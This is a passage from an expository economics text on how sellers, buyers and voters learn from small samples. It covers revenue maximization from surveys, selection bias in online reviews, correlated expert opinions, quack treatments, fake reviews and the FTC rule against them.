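| Regular | 1/ε³ | 8 times |
| Any, with values between 1 and H | H/ε² | 4 times |

The figure of 1/ε³ for regular distributions follows from two facts. If the best price sells to at least a share δ of customers, a survey on the order of 1/(δε²) is large enough, because the respondents with values that high may be as few as a share δ of the sample, and the seller must estimate their number to within a fraction ε. If the distribution is regular, he can ignore all prices that sell to less than a share ε of customers and lose at most a fraction ε of his revenue, so he can set δ = ε.

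The figure for MHR distributions is surprisingly low, because estimating the revenue from even one price to within ε takes about 1/ε² interviews. Huang and colleagues explain that the seller can choose a good price without estimating its revenue that accurately. If his sample happens to include too many people with low values, he underestimates the revenue from the best price and from nearby prices by about the same amount, so their ranking changes little. The revenue curve also falls away from its peak at least quadratically, which limits the number of prices he could mistake for the best one.

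### Why rare high values cause trouble

All these results restrict the distribution of customers' values, and some restriction is necessary. Suppose each customer has a value of M with probability 1/M and a value of 0 otherwise. The best price is M, which earns 1 per customer on average. But a seller who surveys far fewer than M people will probably find nobody with a positive value, and so cannot tell what M is.

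Heavy tails can also mislead a seller who does meet the rare customers. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which most customers have a value of 1 and a share of roughly C/4ᵏ have a value of 4ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3, … With C = 3/8, the best price is 1, which earns 1 per customer, while every price of 4ᵏ earns 1/2. If the seller interviews 4ᵏ people, there is about a 5 per cent chance that at least two of them have a value of exactly 4ᵏ. A price of 4ᵏ then earns at least 2 per person in his sample, so he does not charge 1. This can happen with samples of 4, 16, 64 and every later power of 4, so his expected revenue never converges to the best possible.

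The remedies all reduce the weight of a few high answers. Huang and colleagues' guarded version of the empirical rule excludes prices that too small a share of respondents would pay. Hanneke and colleagues cap the price at a level that rises slowly with the size of the survey, and prove that revenue then converges to the best possible for every distribution. Both methods require a choice of threshold, and the right threshold depends on the kind of distribution. Guo, Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization*, avoid this choice by lowering every estimate by its likely error. If a share q of m respondents would pay a price, the error is about √(q(1 − q)/m). With 100 respondents, the error is 0.05 for a price that half of them would pay, which is a tenth of the estimate. For a price that only one would pay, the error is about 0.01, roughly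 as large as the estimate, so a single extravagant answer has almost no influence.

The figures in the table are for the hardest distribution in each class at each survey size. A seller faces one fixed distribution, and may learn about it much faster. Hanneke and colleagues show that his shortfall shrinks exponentially with the number of interviews if only finitely many values are possible. With unbounded values, it shrinks at a rate close to 1/√n after n interviews, as long as some finite price is best. If revenue keeps rising towards a limit that no price attains, the shortfall can shrink arbitrarily slowly.

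Heavier tails also reduce the revenue a seller can guarantee relative to personalized pricing, in which each customer pays her full value and average revenue equals the mean of the distribution. Kleer, van Leeuwaarden and Noordenbos (2026), in *Personalised versus Posted Pricing from Samples*, prove that for MHR distributions the best use of n answers is to charge their average, which guarantees a fraction (n/(n + 1))ⁿ⁺¹ of the mean. This is 0.25 for one answer, 0.30 for two and 0.35 for ten. Full knowledge of the distribution guarantees only 1/e, or about 0.37, so a few answers are enough for most of the achievable guarantee. With heavier tails, the average is no longer the best statistic and the guarantee falls. For distributions halfway between MHR and regular on the paper's scale, one answer guarantees 1/6 of the mean and full knowledge guarantees 1/4.

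### Trying prices, and deciding when to stop

People may find it hard to name their value, so a seller may prefer to offer a price and see whether they buy. He learns less from each trial than from an interview, which shows whether that person would buy at any given price. Jin and colleagues find that after one interview, a seller facing an MHR distribution needs about 1/ε² trials, compared with 1/ε^1.5 interviews if he uses no trials. For regular distributions, he needs about 1/ε³ with either method.

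Jin and colleagues also find that conducting a small fraction of the necessary interviews barely reduces the number of trials in either class. But the seller needs at least one interview, because without it he doesn't know whether values are in cents or in thousands, and no fixed number of trials can guarantee him any given share of the best revenue.

None of these results takes account of what interviews cost. To do so, we can treat the survey as a stopping problem like those in the section on sequential sampling. Suppose each customer would pay either €10 or €20, the seller starts with a uniform prior over the share θ who would pay €20, and an interview costs €50. Charging €20 instead of €10 changes his revenue per customer by 20θ − 10. This is ten times the difference between the Clasher's two actions in matching pennies, so with N customers he should follow the Clasher's stopping rule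 for a cost of 5/N per observation:

- With fewer than 30 customers, he conducts no interviews, because the first would raise expected revenue by only €1.67 per customer.
- With between 30 and 200, he conducts one and charges what that person would pay.
- With slightly more than 200, he conducts a second interview, and a third if the first two disagree.
- With 1,000, he never conducts more than 97, and he comes close to that number only if the answers remain almost evenly divided.

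The right size of the survey thus depends on the size of the market and on the answers. How much research is done can also depend on who can end it. *Collective Sampling* gives the example of a company board that commissions market research before an acquisition. The board learns too little if any member can end the research, and may learn too much if ending it requires unanimity. Unanimity doesn't always lead to too much research, because members who share control over when to stop expect to gain less from continuing, and so want to stop earlier than they would on their own.

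### When answers set the respondent's own price

Respondents who will also be the customers can have a reason to understate their values. If the seller charges a respondent the value she states, she gains nothing from the purchase by answering honestly and does better by naming a lower figure. If he charges a group the average of its answers, every member can lower the price by understating her value, and none can gain by overstating it. The seller still has hard information, the answers, but he needs soft information about the respondents' motives to interpret it. If everyone names the lowest figure allowed, he learns nothing from the answers.

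In a group of n respondents, understating one's value lowers the average by only 1/n of the understatement, so in a large survey even a mild dislike of lying may keep people honest. Under the empirical rule, understating can backfire. If two respondents with values of 0.4 and 0.6 answer honestly, the seller charges 0.4. If the first claims 0.25, the seller charges 0.6 and that respondent no longer buys.

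A standard solution is to set each person's price from other people's answers. The seller divides the customers randomly into two halves and charges each half the price that the empirical rule gives for the other. No customer's answer affects her own price, so she has no reason to lie. Huang and colleagues observe that an earlier analysis of such a scheme, by Balcan and colleagues, amounts to a guarantee for the empirical rule with half as many answers, since each price is based on only half of the sample.

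This doesn't help a seller who faces a single buyer, such as a university laboratory licensing a patent or an heir selling a painting to a dealer. The buyer probably knows the market better than he does. Tang, Tao and Wang (2026), in *Pricing with an Informed Buyer*, show how he can use her knowledge. He obtains one comparable value s, for example from an independent appraisal, and keeps it secret. He then offers the item at price s, and the buyer must accept or refuse before she sees s. She knows the average of s and accepts if her own value is above it, so the seller in effect charges the mean of the distribution without knowing that mean. In the uniform example, she accepts if her value is above 1/2 and pays 1/2 on average. The seller earns 1/4, the best possible revenue, whereas announcing s as the price would have earned him 1/6.

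The buyer can also report something about the distribution with no incentive to lie. Suppose she names a number x and pays half of x + s²/x, where s is the secret value. Her expected payment is lowest if x is the square root of the average of s², so a false report raises it. For MHR distributions, Tang and colleagues calculate that charging 82 per cent of the secret value guarantees 0.77 of the best revenue, and that a more elaborate rule reaches about 0.79. A seller who posts a price based on one value can guarantee at most 0.648.

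Under this scheme, the buyer must know the mean and accept the risk of paying more than the item is worth to her, as when her value is 0.6 and s is 0.9. That may suit a dealer who buys many paintings, but probably not a shopper buying her first.

### A monopolist whose customers sample one another

Buyers themselves have to sample when the value of a product depends on how many others own it. Salant and Cherry apply SESI, their equilibrium for players who estimate others' behaviour from a sample, to a status good such as designer clothing. A consumer gets a benefit θ, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, but loses 1 if she meets another owner in any of four random encounters. If a share α of people own the good, she expects to lose about 1 − e^(−4α). She sees the price and estimates α. The monopolist has no production costs and knows how she makes her estimate.

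If consumers know the true share α of people who buy, then at price p those with θ above p + 1 − e^(−4α) buy. The monopolist can therefore sell to a share α by charging e^(−4α) − α. His profit is highest when he charges 0.45 and sells to 13.5 per cent of people.

Suppose instead that each consumer sees one other person and assumes that everyone has made the same choice. Someone who sees an owner expects to lose 0.98 and doesn't buy at any price above 0.02. Someone who sees a non-owner expects no loss and buys if θ is at least p. In equilibrium the share of owners is α = (1 − α)(1 − p), so the price is 1 − α/(1 − α), and profit is highest at α ≈ 0.29. With two observations and Beta estimation, a consumer who sees one owner and one non-owner expects to lose about 0.75. At the profit-maximizing price, only consumers who see two non-owners buy, so α = (1 − α)²(1 − p).

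| What each consumer knows | Price | Share who buy | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true share of owners | 0.45 | 0.135 | 0.060 |
| One other person's choice | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Two other people's choices | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

(Salant and Cherry give 0.62 for the price in the last row, but the equation gives 0.61.)

The monopolist earns almost three times as much from consumers who sample one person as from those who know demand, so he has no reason to publish his sales. This follows from the curvature effect described earlier. Because e^(−4α) is convex, consumers whose estimates of demand are right on average still overestimate how exclusive the good is. Salant and Cherry prove that, for every unbiased inference procedure that meets their two other conditions, profit falls as the sample grows but always exceeds the profit from informed consumers.

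The mistake leaves every buyer worse off than if they had not bought the good. When each person sees one other person, 29 per cent of people own the good and an owner's expected loss is 0.69. This loss and the price of 0.59 add up to 1.28, which is more than the highest possible benefit of 1.

The monopolist's preference for uninformed consumers depends on their taking their samples at face value. If consumers instead start from a uniform prior and each sees one other person, a consumer who sees a non-owner still suspects that many people own the good, so she expects to lose 0.62 instead of nothing. The monopolist can then earn only about 0.030, half of what he would earn from informed consumers, so he would gain from publishing his sales.

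### Producers who sample one another

In Salant and Cherry's model of a competitive market, the producers do the sampling. Each can make one unit and must decide whether to do so before knowing the market price. Costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across producers. The price P(Q) falls as the total quantity Q rises. Producers know this inverse demand function, but they estimate Q from the decisions of a few other producers.

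Suppose P(Q) = (1 − Q)², which is convex. If producers know Q, everyone whose cost is below the price produces, so Q = (1 − Q)² and both quantity and price are about 0.38. If each observes one other producer, those who see someone producing expect a price of 0 and stay out, while those who see someone idle expect a price of 1 and produce. In equilibrium, half of them produce and the price is 0.25. Those who produce are a random half, so their average cost is 0.50 and they lose 0.25 each on average. With two observations, quantity falls to about 0.44 and the price rises to about 0.32.

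If inverse demand is concave, producers supply too little instead of too much. With P(Q) = 1 − Q², informed producers would supply 0.62 at a price of 0.62, but producers who see one other producer's output supply 0.50 at a price of 0.75. Salant and Cherry prove that under every unbiased procedure, producers supply too much and the price is too low if inverse demand is convex, and the reverse holds if it is concave. A trade association that published output figures would thus raise the price in the convex case and lower it in the concave case.

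### Competition for customers who check one fee

The status-good monopolist benefits from his customers' ignorance but does not create it, whereas the firms in Spiegler's *Competition over agents with boundedly rational expectations* (2006) choose prices that make sampling misleading. For example, banks each offer many services and set a separate fee for each. Each service creates a total value of 1, which the fee divides between the bank and the customer. A customer doesn't know which services she will need, so she picks one at random and chooses the bank with the lowest fee for it. This is the S(1) procedure from the section on fixed samples. She then pays that bank's fees on whatever services she uses.

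If two banks each gave customers half of the surplus on every service, each would attract half of the customers and earn 0.25 per customer in the market. But one of them could instead give customers 0.51 on 90 per cent of its services and nothing on the rest. It would then win 90 per cent of customers, keep an average of 0.54 from each, and earn about 0.49 per customer in the market. Banks therefore vary their terms. Spiegler finds a single symmetric equilibrium, in which the customer's share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across services, so each bank gives away half of the surplus on average.

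Adding banks does not raise customers' average share of the surplus. With three banks, each gives customers the whole surplus on 38 per cent of its services and between 0 and 0.57 on the others, so the average is still one half. As the number of banks grows, their terms approach the two extremes, with half of all services free and half at the full price, and their joint profit stays at one half. Banks respond to competition only by varying their terms more across services, which makes a customer more likely to find an attractive fee somewhere and misjudge the rest. If firms also choose the quality of each service, and quality becomes increasingly expensive to raise, they provide too much quality on some services and customers bear the whole loss.

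Customers can even lose by entering the market. In the 2005 working-paper version, Spiegler gives them an alternative that they know is worth more than one half, say 0.8. Banks then make half of their services free and charge the full price for the other half. With five banks, 97 per cent of customers find at least one free service, give up the alternative, and end up with 0.5 on average.

The result holds only if a customer learns nothing about the services she will use from the one she checks. If she knows she will use exactly one service and checks that one, banks have to compete on it and she gets the whole surplus. If all customers check the same prominent item, such as the interest rate on the main account, banks compete on that and charge what they like for anything customers never look at. Firms that had to offer the same terms on every service could not mislead anyone, because a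 customer who checked one service would know the terms of all of them. In this model, such a rule would give customers the whole surplus, while adding any number of competitors would not.

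## Reviews and expert opinion

A shopper who reads reviews learns how satisfied earlier buyers were, which depends on their tastes as well as on the product, whereas a customer who checks a bank fee learns that fee exactly. Those earlier buyers also read reviews before they bought, so the shopper's sample consists of people who decided to buy after reading earlier reviews.

Suppose a product is worth Q + θ euros to a shopper. Q is its quality, which is the same for everyone, and θ is her own taste for it, which is uniformly distributed between −10 and 10 across shoppers. She knows θ, because she can see the style and size, but she doesn't know Q. The price is €10 and the true quality is 5, so she should buy if her θ is above 5, which is true for a quarter of shoppers.

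She reads n reviews in which earlier buyers state what the product was worth to them. She takes the average as her estimate of Q and buys if the estimate plus her θ exceeds 10. If the seller had given the product to random people and they had all reviewed it, their tastes would average 0 and their reviews would average 5, apart from sampling error. A large n would then lead her to the right decision.

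### Buyers as reviewers

Now let purchases generate the reviews. If the first buyers happen to know the quality, their tastes lie between 5 and 10 and average 7.5, so their reviews average 12.5. Readers who take this at face value buy if their θ is above −2.5. The tastes of this larger group average only 3.75, so its reviews average 8.75, and the next readers are more cautious. The process settles at the average x that reproduces itself:

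x = Q + E[θ | θ > 10 − x]

The last term is the average taste of those who buy when they believe that quality is x. In the example, x = 10, and half of the shoppers buy instead of a quarter. They get €0 on average after paying the price. The losses of the buyers who should not have bought cancel out the gains of the others, so shoppers as a group are no better off than if the product did not exist. Reading more reviews reduces the sampling error but not this error.

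Besbes and Scarsini (2018) prove in *On Information Distortions in Online Ratings* that the average converges to the solution of this equation for a broad class of taste distributions. This limit exceeds the true quality unless the product is so good that everyone would buy it. The overestimate is largest for low-quality products, which only enthusiasts buy. Chen, Li and Talluri (2019) find a larger upward bias for niche products in *Reviews and Self-selection Bias with Operational Implications*.

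Also, only some buyers write reviews. Suppose in the example that buyers who regret their purchase are half as likely to write a review as those who are pleased with it. The average then settles at about 10.6, and 53 per cent of shoppers buy. They lose €0.30 each on average, so the reviews leave shoppers worse off than if the product did not exist.

Besbes and Scarsini find it somewhat reassuring that the long-run average rating rises with quality, but this ensures that a better product gets a better rating only if the products are otherwise alike. In the example, x = (2Q + 10 + price)/3, so a higher price also raises the rating, because only keener buyers still buy. A product of quality 4 that costs €13 has a long-run average rating of 10.3, higher than the 10.0 for a product of quality 5 that costs €10.

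### How well ratings track quality

Bart de Langhe, Philip Fernbach and Donald Lichtenstein compared Amazon ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories, such as bike helmets and smoke alarms, with test scores from the magazine Consumer Reports. According to CU Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016), the product with the higher user rating did better in the tests only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Ratings did not predict resale prices either.

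*Navigating by the stars* also reports in its abstract that many averages rest on too few ratings to be informative and that more expensive products get higher ratings. De Langhe and his colleagues attribute the effect of price to marketing, since people rate the more expensive of two equally good products more highly. The selection effect would produce the same pattern even if price had no influence on anyone's experience, so the correlation alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. The 57 per cent figure also partly reflects a difference in what is measured, because laboratories test performance and buyers may care about colour or comfort.

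Shoppers in the study relied heavily on the average rating, whether it was based on a few ratings or many. They behaved like the players in the fixed-sample models.

### Readers who correct for selection

The average review is hard information, but readers need soft information about who buys to correct it. If everyone in the example correctly believes that quality is y, buyers' tastes average 10 − y/2, so reviews average 10 + y/2. A reader who sees an average of x can therefore infer that y = 2(x − 10). If all readers do so, the average settles at 12.5, and they infer the true quality, 5.

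Besbes and Scarsini show that such a rule leads readers to the true quality under a mild condition on tastes, even if they see only the average and not the number of reviews. The total losses of N shoppers then grow no faster than √N, while the losses of shoppers who take reviews at face value grow in proportion to N. But readers need to know how tastes are distributed and how other readers reason. If the others take reviews at face value, the average is 10, and a reader who applies the rule above infers a quality of 0.

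Careful readers can also harm those who take reviews at face value. Among others like himself, a face-value reader believes that quality is 10 and loses €0.63 on average compared with a shopper who knows the truth. Among careful readers, he sees an average of 12.5, buys more readily, and loses €1.41.

*Bayesian Social Learning from Consumer Reviews* (Ifrach, Maglaras and colleagues, 2019) models shoppers who use Bayes' rule to infer whether a product's quality is high or low. Buyers post a like or a dislike, and each shopper sees all earlier reviews in order and takes into account what each reviewer had read before buying. Shoppers almost surely learn the quality in the long run if some people would buy the product even knowing its quality was low.

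Otherwise, buying can stop for good. Suppose that shoppers value a product at between 0 and 1 if its quality is low, that high quality adds 1 to each shopper's value, and that the price is 1.2. Once the probability of high quality falls below 20 per cent, nobody buys or writes a review, so the belief never changes. This does little harm if quality is low, but a few early dislikes can also end the sales of a good product. In models of herding, people who copy one another's choices can stay wrong even though everyone keeps acting. Here reviews reflect the buyer's own experience, so shoppers would correct a mistaken belief if they kept buying.

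A seller who doesn't know the quality himself has reason to prevent such a halt. In the same example, with no production costs and even odds of high quality, his best price earns 0.5625 per shopper while shoppers remain uncertain. Once they know the quality, he earns 1 if it is high and 0.25 if it is low, or 0.625 on average. Ifrach and colleagues prove that learning raises the seller's expected revenue in general, and that he can profit from temporarily selling below cost to collect reviews. The seller of the status good, by contrast, gained when buyers misjudged how many people owned it.

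### How the display changes the speed

A second example shows how much the reviews teach. A product gives a buyer a net benefit of Q + θ + ε, where Q is 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, θ is her taste, uniform between −1 and 1, and ε is luck, uniform between −2 and 2. She learns ε only after buying, and posts a like if the net benefit is positive. The share of buyers who post a like depends on what shoppers believed:

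| | Shoppers are sure it is bad, so half buy | Shoppers are sure it is good, so all buy |
|---|---|---|
| It is good | 87.5% | 75% |
| It is bad | 62.5% | 50% |

Higher expectations bring in less enthusiastic buyers and lower the share of likes, so the order of reviews matters. Starting from even odds, a Bayesian reader puts the probability that the product is good at 39.0 per cent after a like followed by a dislike, and at 37.9 per cent after a dislike followed by a like. A dislike is weaker evidence when it follows a like, because the buyer was less keen, and a like is weaker evidence when it follows a dislike, because the buyer was keener. Ifrach and colleagues prove that, under a weak condition on the distribution of luck, the earlier review counts for more.

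Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Reviews*, calculate how fast readers learn. Suppose a share a of reviews are likes, and the reader asks how well this fits a product that would get a share b. The average weight of evidence per review against that product is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

After many reviews, the probability that she still gives to the wrong quality shrinks by a factor of about e^(−D) with each further one.

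Suppose the product is bad and shoppers have nearly worked this out, so 62.5 per cent of reviews are likes. A reader who sees the whole sequence of reviews knows that recent buyers had low expectations and would have liked a good product 87.5 per cent of the time, so D is 0.20. A reader who sees only the overall share of likes cannot tell what earlier buyers believed. She reasons that if the product were good, shoppers would have found out and bought freely, and 75 per cent of reviews would be likes, so D is only 0.04. Going from even odds to a thousand to one that the product is bad takes the first reader about 35 reviews and the second about 180.

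The share of likes can also fail completely as a guide to quality. In another example from Acemoglu and colleagues, about 75 per cent of reviews are likes if the product is bad and everyone knows it, because only enthusiasts buy it, but only about 63 per cent are likes if it is good and everyone knows it. People who see the share are guaranteed to learn the quality if a good product's lowest share, across everything shoppers might believe, is higher than a bad product's highest. This holds in the table, where the two figures are 75 and 62.5 per cent.

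More information can also slow learning. Suppose a platform reports likes as a share of all visitors, including those who didn't buy. A good reputation then raises the share by attracting buyers. In the example, once shoppers know the quality, 75 per cent of visitors like a good product and 31 per cent like a bad one, a much wider gap than among reviews. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when higher expectations raise the share of favourable reports in this way, and the shares for good and bad products never overlap, readers learn faster from the summary than from the full sequence of the same reports.

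For a given type of display, finer categories always help. A breakdown by stars is better than an average score, and separate figures for different groups of customers are better than one figure for all. But this assumes that people keep using the categories in the same way. If a platform adds a new option, reviewers may change what they mean by the old ones, which may slow learning.

Crapis, Ifrach and colleagues (2015), in *Monopoly Pricing in the Presence of Social Learning*, show that buyers who follow an intuitive rule instead of Bayes' rule can also learn the quality under certain conditions. All these results assume that shoppers take in the whole record or a summary of it, but many read only the first few reviews, so the order on the page matters. According to the full title of *Social Learning with Limited Attention* (2024), negative reviews persist when the newest reviews appear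 first.

Showing shoppers only the latest review can reduce sales, because a dislike discourages the purchases that would replace it and so stays at the top longer than a like. Suppose half of shoppers buy after seeing a like and a tenth after seeing a dislike, and 80 per cent of buyers post a like while the rest post a dislike. One review in five is then negative, but a negative review is at the top 56 per cent of the time, and 28 per cent of shoppers buy. If the platform showed each shopper a randomly chosen past review instead, 42 per cent would buy.

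### Popular and unpopular options

A shopper choosing between two hotels will usually find more reviews of the more popular one. In Danenberg and Spiegler's model, hotel B is better than hotel A by t, and each review measures a hotel's value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. If a share q of guests choose B, then nq of the shopper's n reviews are about B and n(1 − q) are about A. She chooses the hotel with the higher average review.

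The difference between the two averages has variance 1/(nq) + 1/(n(1 − q)), which equals 1/(nq(1 − q)). The probability that B comes out ahead must reproduce B's share, so

q = Φ(t√(nq(1 − q))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Danenberg and Spiegler prove that this equation has exactly one solution. If the reviews were split equally, the probability would be Φ(t√n/2). For t = 1, the results are:

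| Reviews in total | Share choosing the worse hotel | Same, if reviews were split equally | Reviews of the worse hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.8% | 5.7% | 1.4 |
| 30 | 7.5% | 0.3% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 3.4% | under 0.0001% | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | practically 0 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | practically 0 | 10 |

When few people choose the worse hotel, it has few reviews, so its average rating is erratic and occasionally higher than the other hotel's. As the total number of reviews, n, grows, the worse hotel's share of customers falls, which slows the growth in its reviews. Increasing n from 10 to 10,000 adds only about eight reviews of the worse hotel. Its share therefore falls roughly like 1/n, whereas it would fall exponentially if both hotels had the same number of reviews.

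Grouping reviews by type of guest can lead guests to make more mistakes. Suppose all guests prefer B to A, but some care more about the difference. If each guest sees only the reviews of similar guests, those who care most see very few reviews of A and make more mistakes, while those who care least make fewer. Danenberg and Spiegler prove that mistakes increase overall if B's advantage is not too large. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, where readers are Bayesian, separate figures for each group always speed up learning, because readers know how much weight to give a small number of reviews.

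But discounting small samples can keep a good hotel unpopular. Suppose two hotels are equally good, both are better than the shopper expects, and she pulls the average of a small sample towards her low expectation. If one hotel becomes less popular, it gets fewer reviews, so she discounts them more and is less likely to choose it. For example, suppose the quality of both hotels is two prior standard deviations above the prior mean, and all the reviews together would be exactly as informative as the prior if they were about a single hotel. Then an equal split is an equilibrium, but so is one in which 94 per cent of guests choose one hotel and 6 per cent the other. Shoppers who took the average review at face value would always split equally between identical hotels.

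### The market for quacks

The products discussed so far differ in quality or taste, but in *The market for quacks* (Spiegler, 2006), healers sell treatments that do nothing. Patients recover with probability α whether or not they are treated. Rational patients would pay nothing, but the patients in the model rely on anecdotes.

In one version of the model, recovery is worth 1 to a patient and treatment costs the quacks nothing. Each patient hears one story about each of n quacks and one about somebody who did nothing. She chooses the option whose story has the best outcome after subtracting the price. This is the payoff sampling described earlier, with one trial of each option.

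1. If the untreated person recovered, she buys nothing, since doing nothing is free. This happens with probability α.
2. Otherwise, she goes to the cheapest quack whose patient recovered, if there is one.
3. A quack who charges the maximum price of 1 sells only if his own story is a success and all the others are failures. He earns α(1 − α)ⁿ per patient in the market.
4. Quacks randomize their prices, and every price they use must earn the same. Their joint profit is therefore nα(1 − α)ⁿ, which is also what patients lose.

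With a recovery rate of 20 per cent, this gives:

| Quacks | Share of patients treated | Average price paid | Loss per patient in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 54% | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 71% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 79% | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Each additional quack lowers the price, but also makes it more likely that a patient hears of a miracle cure. With few quacks the second effect is stronger, so more competition hurts patients until there are about five quacks. The patients' loss in Spiegler's model also first rises and then falls with the recovery rate. If hardly anyone recovers, there are few success stories, and if nearly everyone does, doing nothing looks about as good as treatment.

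Competition eventually protects patients' money, unlike that of the bank customers in the last section, but it never stops the treatments. If each treatment used up materials or time, the waste would keep growing with the number of quacks.

### Experts who share their errors

Instead of collecting anecdotes, the shopper can ask experts. An expert's opinion is usually more accurate than a customer's, but experts read the same literature, attend the same demonstrations and often test the same sample, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

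Suppose each of n experts states the true value plus an error with variance 1, and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The variance of the average opinion is

[n + n(n − 1)ρ]/n² = [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

With m independent opinions it would be 1/m. Setting the two equal shows that n correlated opinions are worth

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler analysed this limit in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985).

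| Correlation | 2 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Each expert's error acts like the sum of a part common to all experts, with variance ρ, and an independent part, with variance 1 − ρ. Averaging experts' opinions reduces only the independent part. Suppose a customer's report has four times the error variance of an expert's, but customers' errors are independent. With ρ = 0.3, 14 customers are then as informative as 3.5 experts with independent errors, and more informative than any number of experts whose errors share a common part.

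A reader who overlooks the correlation thinks ten such experts have reduced the variance to 0.10, when it is 0.37. If the experts differ in accuracy, the best estimate can lie outside the range of their opinions. Suppose one expert's error has a standard deviation of 1 and another's a standard deviation of 2, with a correlation of 0.8. The combination with the smallest variance gives the first a weight of 4/3 and the second a weight of −1/3. If the first estimates a painting's value at €10,000 and the second at €13,000, the best estimate is €9,000. The second expert tends to exaggerate the errors they share, so his higher figure suggests both are too high. But a buyer rarely knows the correlation well enough to rely on this.

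The limit also applies to reviews if reviewers influence each other. Besbes and Scarsini cite studies in which seeing earlier ratings affected the ratings people left. Selection has a similar effect, because an error shared by all buyers doesn't average out, however many of them write reviews.

### Experts with an interest

An expert may also profit from the choice he recommends. Suppose 30 per cent of cars brought to a garage need a major repair. Half of mechanics recommend it only when it is needed, and the other half recommend it to everyone. After one recommendation, the probability that the driver needs the repair is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5), or 46 per cent. A second recommendation from an independently chosen mechanic raises it to 63 per cent. But if all mechanics in town work for the same chain on the same commission, the second opinion adds nothing. Advice against the repair is conclusive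 in this example, because no mechanic gains by advising against a repair that is needed.

The share of dishonest recommendations depends on the market. *A Theory of Fraud and Overtreatment in Experts Markets* (Alger and Salanié, 2006) models experts who both diagnose and sell, and who overtreat even though the market is otherwise competitive. Customers can turn down a recommendation and go elsewhere, and those who know what they need can look for a better price. Experts therefore misstate customers' needs to keep them uninformed. In this model, a mechanic misleads a driver because she can get a second opinion, although that freedom would protect her if his advice were fixed.

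Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, survey the conditions under which experts exploit their customers. They cite Victor Fuchs's 1978 estimate that 10 per cent more surgeons per head leads to about 3 per cent more operations. This is consistent with surgeons creating some of the demand for their services, but the extra surgeons may also treat patients who previously went without.

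### Planted reviews

Sellers have an even more direct interest in what reviews contain, and some buy them. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio collected data from private Facebook groups in which sellers recruited people to review their Amazon products. Buying reviews raised a product's average rating and its number of reviews, but only for a short time. Using a temporary change in Amazon's policy, they found that the manipulation had a large causal effect on sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that the sellers who bought reviews mostly had poor products, not good ones that needed a start.

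Jesper Akesson, Robert Hahn and colleagues measured how much fake reviews harm shoppers in a 2023 experiment with 10,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants chose among five equally priced products on a site resembling Amazon, and some saw fake reviews praising the worst one. The fake reviews led more people to choose it, at an estimated cost of about 12 cents for every dollar spent. A short lesson on how to recognize fake reviews reduced the loss by 44 per cent.

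In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 prohibits businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, including ones generated by AI. It also bans payments that depend on whether a review is positive or negative, undisclosed reviews by company insiders, and threats to suppress criticism. Penalties for knowing violations can exceed $50,000 each. Sellers may still pay for reviews if the payment doesn't depend on their content, and sites are not liable merely for hosting fake ones. Even perfect enforcement would not remove the selection effects, which arise from honest reviews.

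A reader who knows that some reviews may be fake has to estimate how many are. Suppose 80 per cent of genuine reviews are likes when the product is good, and 40 per cent when it is bad. The reader initially thinks the product is equally likely to be good or bad, then sees eight likes and two dislikes. If all ten reviews are genuine, the probability that the product is good is 97 per cent. If sellers of bad products add one fake like for every genuine review, 70 per cent of a bad product's reviews are likes, and the probability falls to 56 per cent.

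If sellers of good products also plant praise, their share of likes rises to 90 per cent and the probability is 45 per cent. Each like is now much weaker evidence than before, but a dislike is exactly as strong, since it is still three times as common for a bad product as for a good one. When all sellers plant praise at the same rate, she should therefore give most weight to complaints, unless rivals are planting those too.

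Fake likes also harm honest sellers. A good product earns eight likes out of ten without cheating, but a reader who assumes that every seller cheats will think a product with that score slightly more likely to be bad. An honest seller can respond by buying fake likes too or by offering verifiable evidence, such as independent test results.

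## Voters who sample other voters

A voter almost never decides who wins, whereas a shopper gets whatever she chooses. If a million other people are each equally likely to vote for either of two candidates, the probability that they tie, so that one more vote settles the result, is about 0.08 per cent. If each is instead 51 per cent likely to vote for a particular candidate, a tie is practically impossible.

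Nash equilibrium rules out very little in a large election. Even if everyone votes for the candidate they all like least, no single voter can change the result, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Excluding weakly dominated actions removes this example, because a vote for the worst candidate can never help, but it leaves equilibria in which everyone votes for a second choice. Myatt (2007), in *On the Theory of Strategic Voting*, considers voters who must unite behind one of two challengers to defeat a third candidate. Almost any fixed assignment of votes is then an equilibrium, unless it leaves a challenger exactly one vote short.

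Osborne and Rubinstein avoid this problem by letting each voter see only a few other votes. Small samples often show a tie, so many voters believe their vote matters.

### A centrist between two wings

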